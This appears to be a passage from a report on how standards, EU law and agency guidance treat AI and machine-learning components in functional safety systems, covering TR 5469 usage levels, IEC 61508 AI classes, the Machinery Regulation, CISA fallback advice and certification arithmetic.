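ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, provides a more detailed scheme. It is a technical report, so it informs developers but does not bind them. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

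TR 5469 classifies AI partly by its role. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains that the usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where AI is outside the safety function and too well separated to affect it. The paper's hydrogen system is an example of level D. Its model predicts how leaked gas will spread, to help operators understand the danger, while an independent emergency shutdown uses a conventional safety logic solver to determine when to trip.

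Level D also lets developers keep updating the model while it is in use. If the model were part of a safety function, these updates would undermine the safety case, because its behaviour would gradually drift from what the developers had tested.

"Conventional" here means without AI, so a conventional safeguard can still be programmable. The Saudi safety controllers that Triton attacked were conventional, so following TR 5469 does not by itself protect an owner from an attacker who can reprogram the safeguard.

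The report also divides AI into three classes, according to how far existing methods can assess it. The third edition of IEC 61508 will define similar classes. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page from the British standards body, gives the scope of the 2025 draft of the first part:

| Class | Can existing methods develop and check it? | Position in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Covered |
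| II | Not fully | Covered, with extra requirements from TS 22440 |
| III | No | Not listed as covered |

For class III, the draft let engineers apply a SIL only to the hardware that runs the software, which would show that the processor was reliable but not that the model's decisions were safe. However, the draft scope of the software part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, named class III alongside the other two classes. The drafts therefore seemed to disagree about class III, which probably includes most large neural networks, and the final texts may differ from both.

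Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), but the new edition has not yet appeared. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). It will not be law, since IEC describes its publications as "recommendations for international use" in the draft of the fourth part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025).

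TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is also unfinished. BSI notes that AI specialists and functional-safety engineers are writing it together. Unlike TR 5469, its first part will contain requirements, including some for non-AI safety functions around AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. Until the series is complete, a developer with a class II component has no finished set of rules to follow.

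### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and binds anyone who sells machinery in the EU. It requires an outside assessor to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, as well as machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers of most other machines can certify them without an outside assessor. The regulation also covers software sold separately as a safety component (IoT M2M Council, *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*).

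It is less clear whether a network that engineers train once and then freeze counts as self-evolving, since it no longer changes in use. Its manufacturer has an interest in arguing that it does not. A frozen network is easier to test than one that keeps learning, but no easier to understand.

A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Either a fixed mechanical end stop or software could enforce the movement limit.

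In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* stopped most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, human oversight and incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

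Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, citing the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Manufacturers may therefore spend about a year and a half under the Machinery Regulation before the detailed AI requirements apply. This suggests that European legislators have decided that learned safety functions should be certified but have not yet settled how to do it.

The July regulation also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger either. A neural network that trips the water heater is plainly a safety component. A learned controller that only saves energy has no safety purpose, and the regulation's preamble excludes systems intended solely to optimise performance. But the controller could still count if its failure would endanger someone.

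A hardwired thermostat might affect that classification. If it cuts the power whatever the controller does, the manufacturer can argue that a controller failure endangers nobody. This reading of the definition is plausible but not settled. If authorities accept it, a cheap thermostat could spare a manufacturer much of the work of certifying a learned controller.

### Advice from security agencies and nuclear regulators

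In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the American cybersecurity agency that led the list, is entirely voluntary. Its main recommendations for control are:

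- Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.
- Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays.
- Owners should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance drops too low.
- Language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

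The main text does not prescribe hardwired trips, even in its sections on oversight and failsafes. A fallback is different from a trip. For example, the owner of a water heater run by a learned controller might have an ordinary temperature controller take over if the tank passes 88 °C. This keeps the water hot and may stop the tank from reaching 90 °C, where the thermostat cuts out. The tank still needs that thermostat, especially if the fallback shares a computer with the learned controller.

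The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need for manual control. An owner who names manual control as the fallback should therefore make operators practise it, though even skilled operators cannot respond to a pressure surge that lasts half a second.

The agencies suggest that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection, which could catch subtler faults. Anomaly detection is reasonable as an additional alarm, but it would be a poor replacement for a pressure limit on a vessel that can burst. An anomaly detector has to classify readings as normal or abnormal, and it can come to classify a slow drift towards danger as normal.

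The US standards agency NIST is revising its guide to operational technology security, which is voluntary for private companies. It released a draft, which is not final, on 21 September 2026 and took comments until 30 November. Eurasia Review reports that the draft brings industrial systems into wider work on "zero trust", which means checking every request even when it comes from inside the network, and that safety and reliability remain essential.

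The same article argues that physical equipment should not always "fail closed", meaning refuse access when a security check fails. If a login service stops working, a plant can safely refuse remote changes to a controller, but it should keep the local controls and independent safety functions running, because some equipment cannot safely stop.

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. It offers principles that build on established nuclear practice, such as defence in depth, and creates no new requirements. Under these principles, the care an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and how autonomously it acts. The binding requirements come from each country's existing rules, which a protection system based on machine learning would also have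 to meet. In Britain, ONR expects evidence for any claimed probability of failure on demand, and American policy calls for diverse means of performing critical functions that a shared digital fault could disable.

### Three ways to treat a learned component

The traditional approach is to keep AI out of the safety function, and railways still do this for their most critical functions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, while a SIL 4 railway function should fail dangerously only about once in 100,000 years. These figures measure different things, because most wrong answers do not cause a hazard. Even so, a model that makes one decision a second with 99% accuracy is wrong 36 times an hour. If only one in a million of those errors were dangerous, the model would still fail dangerously about every three years.

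Excluding AI may leave a machine without a useful safeguard. A camera that detects most people near a robot could prevent injuries even if it falls far short of SIL 4. The railway paper calls for research into AI that could meet high integrity levels, and does not argue for permanent exclusion.

The hydrogen system puts AI behind a conventional safeguard, and the security agencies' advice on fallbacks tends to favour the same approach. It is attractive because engineers can assess the safeguard with existing methods, while the AI can still change. This works well for a tank or a chemical reactor, but less well for a robot that balances on two legs, because cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls this the "fail-passive gap" and finds no dedicated, harmonised standard for how such a robot should react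 in an emergency.

The car industry has gone furthest towards certifying the AI component itself, because no simple cut-out can recognise a pedestrian. Its guidance for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, shifts much of the focus from the program to the training data and tools. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the guidance for assuming that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. Nobody has done so for "level 3" cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Without that step, an assessor can check whether the component meets its target error rate, but not whether that rate makes the car safe enough.

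The European machinery rules also rely on certification when a learned component performs a safety function. This may be practical for modest claims. The test formula used earlier for software also applies to a neural network, so about 460 realistic tests without a failure would support a pfd below 1 in 100, enough for SIL 1 on that measure. For a camera that has to detect people, it is hard to make those tests representative of the lighting, clothing and postures it will encounter, and to repeat them whenever someone retrains the model.
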